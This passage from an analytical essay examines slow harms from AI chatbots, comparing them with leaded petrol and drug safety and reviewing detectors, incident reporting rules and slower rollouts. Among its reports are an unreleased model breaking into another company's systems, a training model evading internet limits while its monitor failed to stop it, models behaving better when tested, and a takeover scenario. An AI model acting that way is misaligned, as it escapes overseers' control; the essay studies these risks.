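With petrol, the evidence did eventually arrive. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a failure in which the evidence might never be clear enough to settle the matter. Someone can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and seeing which works, but they can't learn by trial and error how to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning can search through huge numbers of strategies, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't.

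People will therefore give AI systems measurable substitutes for what they want. A police force might aim to reduce complaints, for instance, and end up suppressing them. Christiano expects people to notice such problems and repair the measures "for a while". But as the systems grow more complex, the repairs become too difficult for human reasoning, and people have to hand them over to further trial and error that pursues another measurable target. Meanwhile many people really are getting richer, and well-informed people disagree about whether things are going well. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. There may never be a point at which people agree that something has gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". (The same essay describes a separate scenario, "going out with a bang", in which AI systems that seek influence cause a sudden breakdown.)

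This is a worse problem than latency. People who wait will eventually see a harm that is merely latent, but waiting may not help in Christiano's scenario, because AI systems have been distorting the measures people would consult. Faster feedback could even make things worse, since a developer that adjusts every release to raise user ratings will get better at raising ratings whether or not its users are better off.

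Christiano bases the scenario on reasoning about incentives and gives no data on how likely it is. The scenario includes a period when correction works. Whether the failure happens depends on how long that period lasts and how people use it, which Christiano doesn't try to estimate.

### When a late correction still counts

Late correction greatly reduced children's exposure to lead. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000, according to Needleman and Gee. But the correction came too late for people who had already grown up with leaded petrol, because the effects of lead are mostly permanent. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate that childhood exposure to leaded petrol lowered the IQ of the living US population by a total of about 824 million points. Lead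 from exhausts also stays in the soil, so the harm kept growing after sales stopped.

This history shows that trial and error can allow terrible harm, but it doesn't show that late lessons are useless. One step in the argument is that newer systems share the old design, which partly counts against that conclusion, because a late lesson still applies to a successor with the same fault. The 1979 findings, for example, still applied to the additive that had gone on sale in the 1920s. The argument is strongest if each generation of models brings a new slow harm, so that developers are always learning about problems in models they have already replaced. The petrol case provides no evidence on this possibility, because the additive stayed the same for seventy years.

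In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), AI safety researcher Max Harms considers whether careful developers could improve a fairly powerful AI step by step until it reliably accepted correction. He agrees with Wentworth that they would probably fail, and puts their chance of success at about 11%. But he doesn't think anyone has shown the stronger claim, that they must fail, since many fields have made progress against problems that looked just as stubborn. A commenter replied that such fields often depend on market feedback, which works only if a fair number of customers can recognise a problem. The market rewarded leaded petrol because drivers could hear that their engines had stopped knocking but couldn't see the harm the exhaust was doing to children.

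How much a late fix helps depends on the kind of harm. Some harms fade once the cause stops. For example, someone who has neglected their friends for a chatbot may be able to win them back. Other harms, like the loss of IQ from lead, are permanent for the people who suffer them, but stopping the cause still protects everyone who comes later. In both cases people can act on what they have learned, and the delay determines how much harm is done before they do. But if a harm takes away people's ability to act, discovering it may not help them.

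Lead exposure partly tests Wentworth's worry about a harm that makes people less capable of dealing with danger. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports a survey from 1976 to 1980 in which nearly 80% of young American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, a level that health authorities later treated as a concern. The country still found the cause and removed it. But a society that loses a few IQ points on average still has plenty of capable scientists, and Wentworth has much larger effects in mind. He makes a related point about organisations that hide their mistakes. He argues that humanity has survived them so far only because twentieth-century capabilities made it hard to wipe out the species.

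Christiano gave a more direct example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Suppose people delegate most of the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees. If people later regret it, they have no other way to do the work, and the AIs are powerful enough to stop them from changing course. Almost everyone active in the world, counting the AIs, would also oppose going back. People might fully understand the problem by then. In a case like this, learning from deployment fails if people detect the harm too late to reverse their decision.

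Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge responded to his dilemma by urging societies to proceed in small steps, keep alternatives available, and avoid decisions that they could not take incrementally. He did not conclude that people should give up on trial and error. People can follow much of his advice before anyone knows what the harm will be. A developer can't tell in advance which slow harms a model will cause, but it can find out how quickly it could withdraw the model and whether the people who rely on the model would have another way to do their work.

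## The case for faster monitoring

A developer that can withdraw a model in a day still needs a reason to do it. If people could see slow harms sooner, developers might keep releasing models as often as they do now and still learn from each one in time. Few people defend this as a complete position, though Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) come close in *Move Fast and Mend Things*. They write that their work is not an endorsement of ever-faster deployment. But they think no single research group or governance body can control the pace, so they want the tools for detecting harm to keep up with the tools for releasing models.

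Some researchers look for early signs of harm in models' behavior, others try to collect complaints faster, and lawmakers have begun to require reports from developers. Only the first approach can shorten a harm's latency. The other two can reduce only the harm that builds up after the latency period (the k/q term in the earlier formula).

### Early signs in what the model writes

A developer can check its model's replies, even though it can't see psychological harm directly. Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft built software that checks each reply for eight behaviours. In four of them, the model presents itself as human by claiming to be conscious, to have lived a human life, to have a body, or to feel emotions. In the others, the model asks the user to stay because it needs the company, presents itself as better than human relationships or a substitute for them, promises to agree with the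 user whatever the evidence, or helps the user invade someone else's privacy. The definitions are narrow. "I'm happy to help" doesn't count as claiming emotions, but an unqualified "I miss you" does.

Real examples with suitable labels are scarce, so the team made its own. It generated conversations to provoke each behaviour, ran them mainly on three commercial models, and had another language model judge every reply three times for each behaviour. This produced 47,062 replies and 373,873 labels, of which only 2.7% were positive. One person labelled a sample of 644 replies by hand and agreed with the language model's labels 92.4% of the time.

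In the best detector, a cheap statistical classifier picks out suspicious replies and a language model examines only those. On human-labelled replies set aside for testing, 86% of the detector's flags were correct and it caught 76% of the real cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. Claims of emotion were the hardest to detect. On 10,066 replies from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with two older OpenAI models, the classifier cut calls to the more expensive language model by about 97%.

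A single flag means little, so Akpinar and colleagues also examined how flags cluster within a conversation. They ran the detector on DelusionEval, a set of real chats from people whose conversations showed signs of delusion, and it flagged 14.9% of the 6,237 replies in 705 conversations. After a reply that showed one of the behaviours, the next reply was more likely than an average reply to show it again, from 3.6 times as likely for claims of emotion to 7.3 times for appeals to stay. Attempts to invade privacy were too rare to measure. Different behaviours also appeared in the same reply far more often than expected by chance.

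These behaviours could cluster without building on themselves, simply because some conversations prompt them more than others. Suppose that in one conversation out of five the user is having a romance with the chatbot, and half the chatbot's replies claim emotions, while the other four conversations contain no such claims. The average rate is 10%. After one claim, the chance that the next reply contains another is 50%, five times the average, even though the claims don't become more frequent as the conversation goes on. A developer can still use the clustering to decide which conversations to look at. But the measurement stops at the end of each conversation, so a developer can't use it to follow a user from one to the next.

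OpenAI has used AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood gets worse, and then to work out whether ChatGPT caused this (Sheahan 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. In one, the assistant ended eight messages in a row with the same question instead of getting on with the task, though asking it once would have been harmless. The method also found known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without instructions on what to look for. More capable models did the job better, so this kind of monitoring may improve as the monitored models do.

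A user's mood is a poor guide to some slow harms, though. Users may sound happier every week as they become dependent on a chatbot or as it confirms their delusions.

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, doubt that text alone can ever be enough. Most of them are clinicians or work in psychiatry, and they point out that two people can write much the same thing in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. They would ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, and how strongly they want to carry on, and then find out how they slept. These measurements come well before a breakdown and are closer to the harm than anything in the chatbot's reply. Morrin and colleagues also describe users drifting into delusions or suicidal crises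 over days or weeks, and when harms develop that quickly, the main delay may be in noticing them.

### What makes an early sign valid

A leading indicator only has to predict a harm to give warning of it. But if developers are going to act on the indicator by changing the model, changing the indicator must also change the later harm. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but cleaning them doesn't lower the risk of cancer. Similarly, a chatbot that tells users it loves them may make them dependent, or loneliness may lead users both to coax out these declarations and to become dependent. In the second case, a developer could train the declarations away and leave users as dependent as before.

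The best way to find out whether the behaviour causes harm is to assign users at random to two versions of the product, one of which shows the behaviour much less, and see whether fewer users of that version come to harm. If the harm takes eighteen months to appear in users' lives, the trial takes at least that long, however fast the software is.

The strongest argument for leading indicators is that a developer may need to wait this long only once. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an early warning sign cut both the detection lag and the committed harm by more than half. A developer with a confirmed indicator could get similar reductions on every later model, provided the harm still arises in the same way. A new feature, such as a much longer memory, could change how it arises.

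People have been talking to chatbots for years, so part of the wait for delayed harms is already over. Morrin and colleagues want clinicians to collect short reports of episodes that seem connected to a chatbot, ask patients to donate their transcripts, and link these to records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Researchers could then check fairly quickly whether a behaviour tends to precede a harm. A behaviour can precede a harm without causing it, as yellow fingers can precede lung cancer, but the check would show which indicators deserve a trial. Morrin and colleagues suggest experiments with people from the same pool, such as comparing chatbots that flatter their users to different degrees.

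Nobody has confirmed that changing any of the eight behaviours reduces harm. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge this and call linking their measurements to users' outcomes the most important next step. Their accuracy figures measure how well software can find the behaviours. An early warning system needs that accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the behaviours predict harm.

### Collecting complaints faster

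People often complain about a product online long before anyone files a report. Rowe and colleagues gathered 5.7 million posts written in 1,000 Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to pick out the 575,000 that described harm or distress from AI. The model summarised each post, extracted the separate complaints, and repeatedly merged similar ones. It then created 12 broad categories and 47 narrower ones from the merged list and assigned the posts to them. The researchers gave it no existing list of AI harms because they wanted to find problems that experts had missed.

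One narrow category, with about 8,500 posts, is grief over losing an AI companion. Rowe and colleagues found no equivalent in any expert classification they reviewed. The number of these posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. The effect appeared in the data within days, much sooner than incidents usually reach public databases. Complaints about AI agents taking actions that users couldn't stop also rose steeply in early 2026, as agents that could operate a user's computer became widely available.

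The data are noisy. Two researchers checked a sample and found that about 30% of the posts the model had accepted were not about AI harm. Rowe and colleagues tolerated this to avoid discarding unusual complaints. They report that the model caught 97% of relevant posts, but they measured this on equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts. The real collection contains far more rejected ones, so the pipeline probably misses more than 3% of relevant posts. Of the 575,000 posts, 45% express general frustration, such as annoyance at a subscription, while 14% describe psychological distress. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male and American.

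Grief over GPT-4o is close to an ideal case for this method, because OpenAI withdrew the model on a known date and users noticed at once and knew whom to blame. Rowe and colleagues say they can detect a harm only when the people affected choose to disclose it. Those people must first recognise the harm and connect it with AI. Some people do this even for slow harms, and one of the 47 categories is addiction and over-reliance. But someone who has gradually stopped seeing friends may think of the chatbot as the one thing that helps, and so not report any harm from it.

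Harms to society are even harder to find this way. More than 70% of the posts describe harm to the person writing, and people can rarely trace a broad social change to a particular product. Rowe and colleagues found some posts on subjects such as the concentration of power, but too few to form a category.

### What developers have to report

The European Union's AI Act has two sets of reporting duties. One applies to high-risk systems, which the Act defines by product and use. Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.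 An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.

The other set of duties covers the most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots. It has applied since August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. Providers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

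Whether a slow harm counts depends on the definition of a serious incident, quoted in a DLA Piper (2025) client briefing. The definition covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to a person's health, among other outcomes. It isn't limited to physical health or to harm that happens quickly, so a psychosis that develops over months of conversation could count. Mild dependence probably wouldn't, even if it affected millions of people, because the harm to each person would not be serious enough. A gradual decline is also hard to describe as an "incident".

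Social harms are less likely to qualify. The definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, but a general loss of independent judgment is none of these. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to negative effects on "the society as a whole", but the Act requires developers to report only incidents.

The American laws are narrower. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027. Both cover only a handful of developers, and only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control over a model. Neither requires public disclosure. On that description, both laws would exclude emotional dependence and one person's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot.

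In September 2026, OpenAI set itself deadlines for disclosing safety incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company aims to publish a case within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, take longer. Any employee can flag a case, and can appeal to senior leaders if they think the company is wrong not to disclose it.

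The scheme covers misalignment, which means models failing to follow human values and safety goals. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the first six cases all came from unreleased models or training runs. If a model behaves as OpenAI intends but some users become dependent on it, OpenAI may have nothing to disclose under the scheme.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Would a slow psychological harm count? |
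|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Possibly, if it seriously harms someone's health |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Possibly, on the same condition |
| California's SB 53 | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches, loss of control | Apparently not |
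| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A few frontier developers | Much the same as SB 53 | Apparently not |
| OpenAI's own scheme | OpenAI, voluntarily | Misaligned model behaviour | Only if misaligned behaviour was involved |

Shorter reporting deadlines would do little for slow harms, because the time limit starts only when someone becomes aware of the problem. Combining reports could help more, since a regulator with cases from several companies and model versions might recognise a pattern that none of the companies could see alone. But Mengesha and colleagues say that reports under the EU rules go to different authorities, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

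The AI Act also requires providers to monitor systems after release, and this monitoring suits slow harms better because it doesn't depend on an incident. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor its code of practice specifies how to analyse the data. A regulator could fill this gap by requiring developers to publish how often each model version shows certain behaviours, such as telling users that it needs them. Publishing these rates would be worth doing only for behaviours that someone has connected with harm.

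### False alarms

Monitoring at this scale produces a lot of flags. On the WildChat sample, the detector from Akpinar and colleagues flagged 1.5% of replies, so a service that sends a billion replies a day would get 15 million flags daily. (The language-model judge working alone flagged only 0.4%. This is odd, because the two-stage detector is meant to flag only what the judge flags too.)

The rarer a behaviour is, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose a detector catches 76% of the replies that show a behaviour and wrongly flags one in 200 of the other replies. If a tenth of all replies show the behaviour, about 6% of the flags are wrong, but if only one reply in a thousand shows it, about 87% are wrong.

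A developer comparing two model versions can tolerate many false alarms if the error rate is the same for both, but it may differ. In conversations with the companion app Replika, the language-model judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming to have a body. Many of these replies contained role-play stage directions, which the judge may have taken literally. A new model could therefore look more dangerous just because it was more popular with role-players.

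Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. Many chatbots respond to signs of a crisis by refusing to continue, which Morrin and colleagues compare to a psychotherapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. Patients whose therapy ends early tend to do worse. This is a reason to test such responses before an automatic detector triggers them, though it doesn't prove that a chatbot's refusal is harmful.

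### Privacy and control of the data

Akpinar and colleagues limit the intrusion by scanning only the model's replies. They suggest checking the detector on synthetic or already published conversations so that staff don't routinely have to read users' chats. They would also encrypt the results, delete them when no longer needed, and never use them to judge individual users.

This works for comparing model versions, but a cumulative harm happens to a particular person. To learn whether eighteen months of worrying replies preceded a breakdown, someone has to link that person's conversations and keep the record for that long. Morrin and colleagues propose doing this with consent, keeping names separate from the data and working in secure research environments. But the people who consent may not be typical, and someone who trusts a chatbot more than their doctor may be especially unlikely to share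 the transcripts. OpenAI's search for worsening moods has a similar limit because it covers only users whose settings let the company use their conversations.

Developers also decide what outsiders can see. The detectors for the eight behaviours need only the text of replies, so an independent group with access to that text could run them. Without access, researchers depend on news reports and whatever companies publish. Mengesha and colleagues searched an incident database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The 2025 range comes from just 12 database entries, three of which cover many people at once. One of those three is based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. With data like these, it is hard to tell whether a higher count means that a product is more harmful, that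 more people use it, or that its developer discloses more.

OpenAI agrees in principle that outsiders need better data. Constantin quotes OpenAI's argument, from its post on the reporting scheme, that people outside the leading AI companies should be able to check the evidence behind decisions about AI's future. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders knew about one incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of another. Social media data are valuable for monitoring partly because developers don't control them.

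### Training away the sign

Once a developer can measure a behaviour, it will be tempted to train the model until the measurement looks good. Morrin and colleagues warn that this makes fixed sets of test questions unreliable, because a model trained on them can score well without becoming safer. The same could happen with the eight behaviours, because the narrow definitions that make them easy to label also make them easy to avoid. A model that never says "I miss you" can still encourage attachment by remembering everything, always being available and never disagreeing.

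Training can also invalidate a confirmed indicator. Suppose a trial shows that people come to less harm when a chatbot makes fewer emotional claims. The trial tested only one way of reducing those claims. If the developer later trains a new model directly against the detector, the claims may fall for a different reason, and nobody will know for another eighteen months whether the harm falls too. A developer that did this with every release, at three-month intervals, would never have a confirmed indicator for the model people were using.

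One solution is to keep the indicator out of training. Sheahan says that OpenAI uses worsening moods only to find conversations to examine more closely, and does not optimise for sentiment. A developer could similarly train on some of the eight behaviours and only observe the others. This offers only partial protection, because a developer that discards every candidate model with a bad score is still selecting for models that score well. It would therefore occasionally have to follow some users for long enough to see whether they were actually better off.

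## The case for slower rollout

Tracking whether users end up better off takes far longer than the three months that may separate one release from the next. Critics of this pace want developers to slow down, which can mean waiting longer between releases, giving a new model to fewer people at first, or requiring a set period of observing those people before expanding access. A developer can do any of these without the others, and each helps with a different part of the delay before harms appear.

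### What slowing down can change

Longer intervals between releases mainly make it easier to trace a harm to a particular model and fix it. With one release a year, someone harmed gradually over eighteen months would have used only two or three versions instead of half a dozen. A harm discovered late is also more likely to involve a model that people still use.

A longer interval between releases can help a developer recognize slow harms, but it doesn't directly protect anyone. Take the earlier invented example, with ten million users, 1,000 harms a year and a latency of eighteen months, and suppose that each version causes a different slow harm at the same rate. With a release every three months, no version stays in use long enough to produce the 25 reports needed to recognize its harm. With a release every six months, each version produces just enough, but the last report arrives two years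 after release, when the version has been out of use for eighteen months. Both schedules lead to 1,000 harms a year.

Giving the model to fewer people at first reduces the harm that builds up unseen, at the price of slower reports.

An observation period gives delayed harms time to appear before most people are exposed. It has to last longer than the latency, and the first group has to be large enough to produce enough cases for the harm to be recognised. The table compares four plans. In the last three, the developer monitors the first group closely enough to find every case in it.

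| Rollout plan | Time to recognition | Harm committed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million people at once | 2 years | 2,000 |
| 100,000 people for six months, then 10 million | about 2 years 4 months | about 1,840 |
| 1 million people until recognition | 1 year 9 months | 175 |
| 100,000 people until recognition | 4 years | 40 |

The six-month pause achieves very little. By its end the model has harmed five people, but none of them shows it yet, so the developer sees no harm and expands. Holding at a million people works much better. The developer finds the harm sooner than it would by releasing to everyone, because it sees every case instead of one in twenty. If it followed all ten million people that closely, it would recognise the harm less than three months earlier than it would with one million, and there would be 1,350 more cases.

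The developer also needs a comparison group, because loneliness and depression are common anyway. It could choose at random who gets access first and compare them with those still waiting. After a full expansion, it would have no comparison group left, the same problem faced by the scientists who looked for people without lead in their bodies.

### Robinson's argument

The best-known recent call for more caution came from David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, helped draft the company's preparedness framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. In October 2026 he resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Its central claim is that "the time for trial and error is over" (quoted in the Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026).

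Robinson accepts that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". But in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he writes that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are getting bigger as systems become more capable.

*OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes his examples more fully. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone at OpenAI knowing. After OpenAI tightened its controls, a model in training got around its limits on internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but didn't automatically shut the model down, which it was designed to do. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* says that two and a half hours passed between the alarm and someone stopping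 the run.

Robinson also cites Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. Christiano warned of a real risk that rapidly accelerating AI could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. If that is right, Robinson argues, a developer that makes a mistake may not get another chance, so it has to get things nearly right the first time.

His concern is therefore catastrophe rather than slow harm. The failures he describes took place within hours or days, before any public release, so a smaller rollout or a longer observation period would not have prevented them. He wants slower and more careful development, with AI companies run like nuclear power stations and busy airports. They would have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*),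 so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. He says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping planes or reactors safe. He also wants a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger models, partly because models may already recognise when people are testing them and behave better.

Some of this applies to slow harms too. Robinson complains that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", and a company that does so has little time to follow the users of the last model. But extra layers of protection would not help if every layer were designed to detect sudden failures, because a chatbot that gradually makes its users dependent might never trigger any of them.

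OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", a spokesperson said. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving live monitoring. It had cancelled a launch that same week after the model failed its safety tests. OpenAI's reply is a reasonable answer to the incidents Robinson cites, though he would presumably say that in the second one the monitoring worked and the response failed. None of these measures involves following users long enough to find a slow harm.

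### Whether nuclear safety is a good model

Karnofsky (2024) explains in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* why AI companies can't simply copy the nuclear industry. American nuclear regulators calculate probabilities for a limited set of accidents, those that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. The dangers people attribute to AI are much broader and vaguer, and include weapons, manipulation, job losses and loss of control. Karnofsky thinks that it could take decades to understand them well enough for the same kind of assessment, and that some questions may have no good answer until dangerous systems exist.

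He recommends that companies publish rough safety rules early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. Trying out imperfect rules could be the fastest way to gather the data that better ones need. He says a demand to stop development until risk management is mature looks less appealing and less realistic once people see how long that could take, and he makes the same point about waiting to regulate. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

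This is an argument for releasing *rules* early, and an early rule can slow the release of models. For example, a company could adopt a rough rule tomorrow that no new model reaches more than a million people in its first year, then revise the number as it learned more. Part of the argument is also out of date. In 2024 Karnofsky could say there were no case studies of the most dangerous kinds of incident, but Robinson later had several examples of models escaping their controls.

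Radiation exposure at nuclear plants is a closer parallel to delayed AI harms than a meltdown is, because it can cause cancer many years later. Plants measure each worker's dose and keep it below a limit rather than waiting for cancers to appear. The dose is a well-supported leading indicator because researchers followed atomic bomb survivors for decades. An AI developer could similarly limit hours of companionship with a chatbot or the length of its memory, but nobody has done the studies needed to set those limits.

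### What medicines show

Drug regulation is a closer comparison than nuclear power, because it combines a strict check before release with records of what the check missed. New drugs go through years of clinical trials before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covered all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and followed them until February 2017. It counted three kinds of safety event: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most serious warning on an American drug label), and an FDA safety communication.

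Of the 222 drugs, 71 (32%) had at least one such event, with a median of 4.2 years from approval to the first. "Many patients are exposed to these medications before the risks become clear," Downing said, as quoted in Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*.

Even a long and expensive process before release misses some harms that take years to find. The review *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier study in which only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. In that study, a drug's estimated chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn reached 20% over 25 years, which is longer than any regulator could make patients wait.

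The 4.2 years reflects more than how long side effects take to develop. Some side effects may be quick but rare, while others need years of use, and in both cases the FDA needs time to investigate and decide. Only the slow ones would call for a longer trial. The number of recorded events also depends on how hard people look. Joseph Ross, one of Downing's co-authors, told The Hospitalist that the safety communications mean the FDA is doing a good job of following new drugs. An industry with no comparable follow-up would record fewer events even if it were no safer.

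The same study links some kinds of hurried approval to more safety events, but not fast review itself. Drugs with accelerated approval, a route that lets promising treatments for serious conditions reach patients on earlier evidence, had 2.2 times the rate, and drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline for a decision had 1.9 times the rate. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. Perhaps the agency finishes quickly when the evidence is clear, and approves near the deadline when it isn't. If so, the strength of the evidence matters more than the speed of the decision, and an AI developer that waited a year without studying anyone would gain little.

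A more recent study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of the 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020 later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. But most of these actions were ordinary new warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. By their definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs would qualify.

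The delays may be getting shorter. Onakpoya and colleagues found that the median time from launch to first withdrawal was ten years for drugs launched after 1960, and that newer drugs tended to be withdrawn sooner. But part of that trend comes from studying only withdrawn drugs, because a recently launched drug can be in the sample only if it was withdrawn quickly.

Only three of the 222 drugs Downing studied left the market for safety reasons. Usually the FDA kept the drug on the market and told doctors more about its risks, which was useful because they were still prescribing the same drug. An AI developer that released a model every three months and took 4.2 years to learn something similar would be about 17 versions further on by then. The evidence from medicine therefore gives some support to longer release intervals and to testing before release. It gives more support to continued monitoring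 after release, since the drugs had already passed a check far stricter than anything AI developers face.

### What waiting costs

During a slower rollout, people who could have used a better product go without it. In the table's third plan, nine million people wait 21 months for the new model, losing 15.75 million years of use in total. The delay prevents 1,825 harms, so about 8,600 years of use are lost for each harm prevented. Many people would accept this to prevent a psychosis or a suicide, but fewer would accept it to prevent a mild dependence. The developer also doesn't know in advance which models have a hidden harm. If only one in ten does, the figure rises to about 86,000 years.

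People who wait for a new model usually still have the previous one, so a delay deprives them only of the improvement. But this also weakens the case for waiting. If the previous model has the same fault, holding back the new one protects nobody from it, and if the new model would have fixed the fault, the delay does harm. A slower rollout protects people only from what is new in the model, such as a much longer memory or a more affectionate manner.

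Sometimes a product is worth using despite a serious harm. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of medicines for rare diseases, describes how the leukaemia drug Iclusig left the American market in 2013 because it could cause life-threatening blood clots. It returned within two months because the benefits outweighed the risk for the few patients who needed it. An AI developer could likewise find that a feature harms most of its heavy users but is valuable to some people with few alternatives.

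Small groups also make rare harms harder to detect. Suppose a harm affects one user in a million each year and takes eighteen months to appear. If a developer follows 100,000 people for two years, it has about a 95% chance of seeing no cases. With ten million users, such a harm would cause only ten cases a year, so missing it might be tolerable unless each case was a disaster. With a billion users, it would cause 1,000 cases a year, and the developer would have expanded because it had seen none in the first group. A slow rollout therefore needs several stages, with monitoring at each, because the first group can rule out only fairly common harms.

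Orphan drugs give a rough idea of what happens when few people use a product. In the same study, 14.5% of the drugs had a serious safety event, on average four years after approval. The wait was about the same in Downing's sample, even though far fewer people take orphan drugs. Small numbers may therefore not slow recognition as much as the invented example suggests, perhaps because patients with rare diseases often see specialists who watch them closely. But the share of drugs affected was less than half of Downing's. The study's narrower definition of a serious event and shorter follow-up may explain the gap, but some harms may also have gone unnoticed.

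### What a short pause can still do

If a harm takes years to appear, a pause of a few months won't reveal it. The pause may still give the developer time to set up version records, recruit users who agree to long-term follow-up, and check that it could withdraw the model without leaving people with no alternative.

A pause can end before anyone has started the follow-up studies. Sales of leaded petrol, for example, resumed after the seven-month inquiry, but the long-term studies never began. Requiring the follow-up to be running before expansion begins would guard against this better than setting only the length of the pause.

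A developer can also start by protecting the people most at risk. Downing and colleagues found that psychiatric drugs had 3.8 times the rate of later safety events. Healio (2017) quotes their suggestion that monitoring "could focus on at-risk drugs", since some warning factors are known at approval. An AI developer could treat features such as romantic role-play or long-term memory more cautiously than a coding tool, or delay them for children and people in a mental health crisis.

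Suppose that 5% of users suffer half of the harms in the earlier example, and the developer can identify them and keep them out. This reduces the harms from 1,000 a year to 500 and takes nothing away from the other 95% of users. Reports come in at half the rate, so recognizing the harm takes two and a half years instead of two, but by then there have been 1,250 harms instead of 2,000.

Identifying these people may be difficult, and would mean asking about their mental health or inferring it from what they write. If the developer excludes them, it also learns little about them from the early results. Before opening access to everyone, it would have to admit a small number of them, with their consent, and follow them for at least as long as the harm takes to appear.

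## How recognition of chatbot harms compares with the pace of releases

The earlier examples assumed a latency of eighteen months and a release every three months. For a few chatbot harms, we can use the actual dates of releases, lawsuits, news stories and reversals to count how many newer models came out before the developer acknowledged the problem.

### How often developers release models

The table lists the main releases by three companies since February 2025. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it includes only the most capable general-purpose models available to ordinary customers, which excludes cheaper versions, specialized coding models and models for vetted users. For Google, it includes the first model in each numbered series. Italics mark a new generation (a new whole number), and all others are point releases.

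Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* and endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long software products stay in service. The dates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 come from ScriptByAI, and those for Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 come from Tech Jack Solutions. The rest are the dates of the companies' launch announcements.

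| OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, Feb 27, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 24, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 25, 2025 |
| *o3*, Apr 16, 2025 | *Claude Opus 4*, May 22, 2025 | *Gemini 3 Pro*, Nov 18, 2025 |
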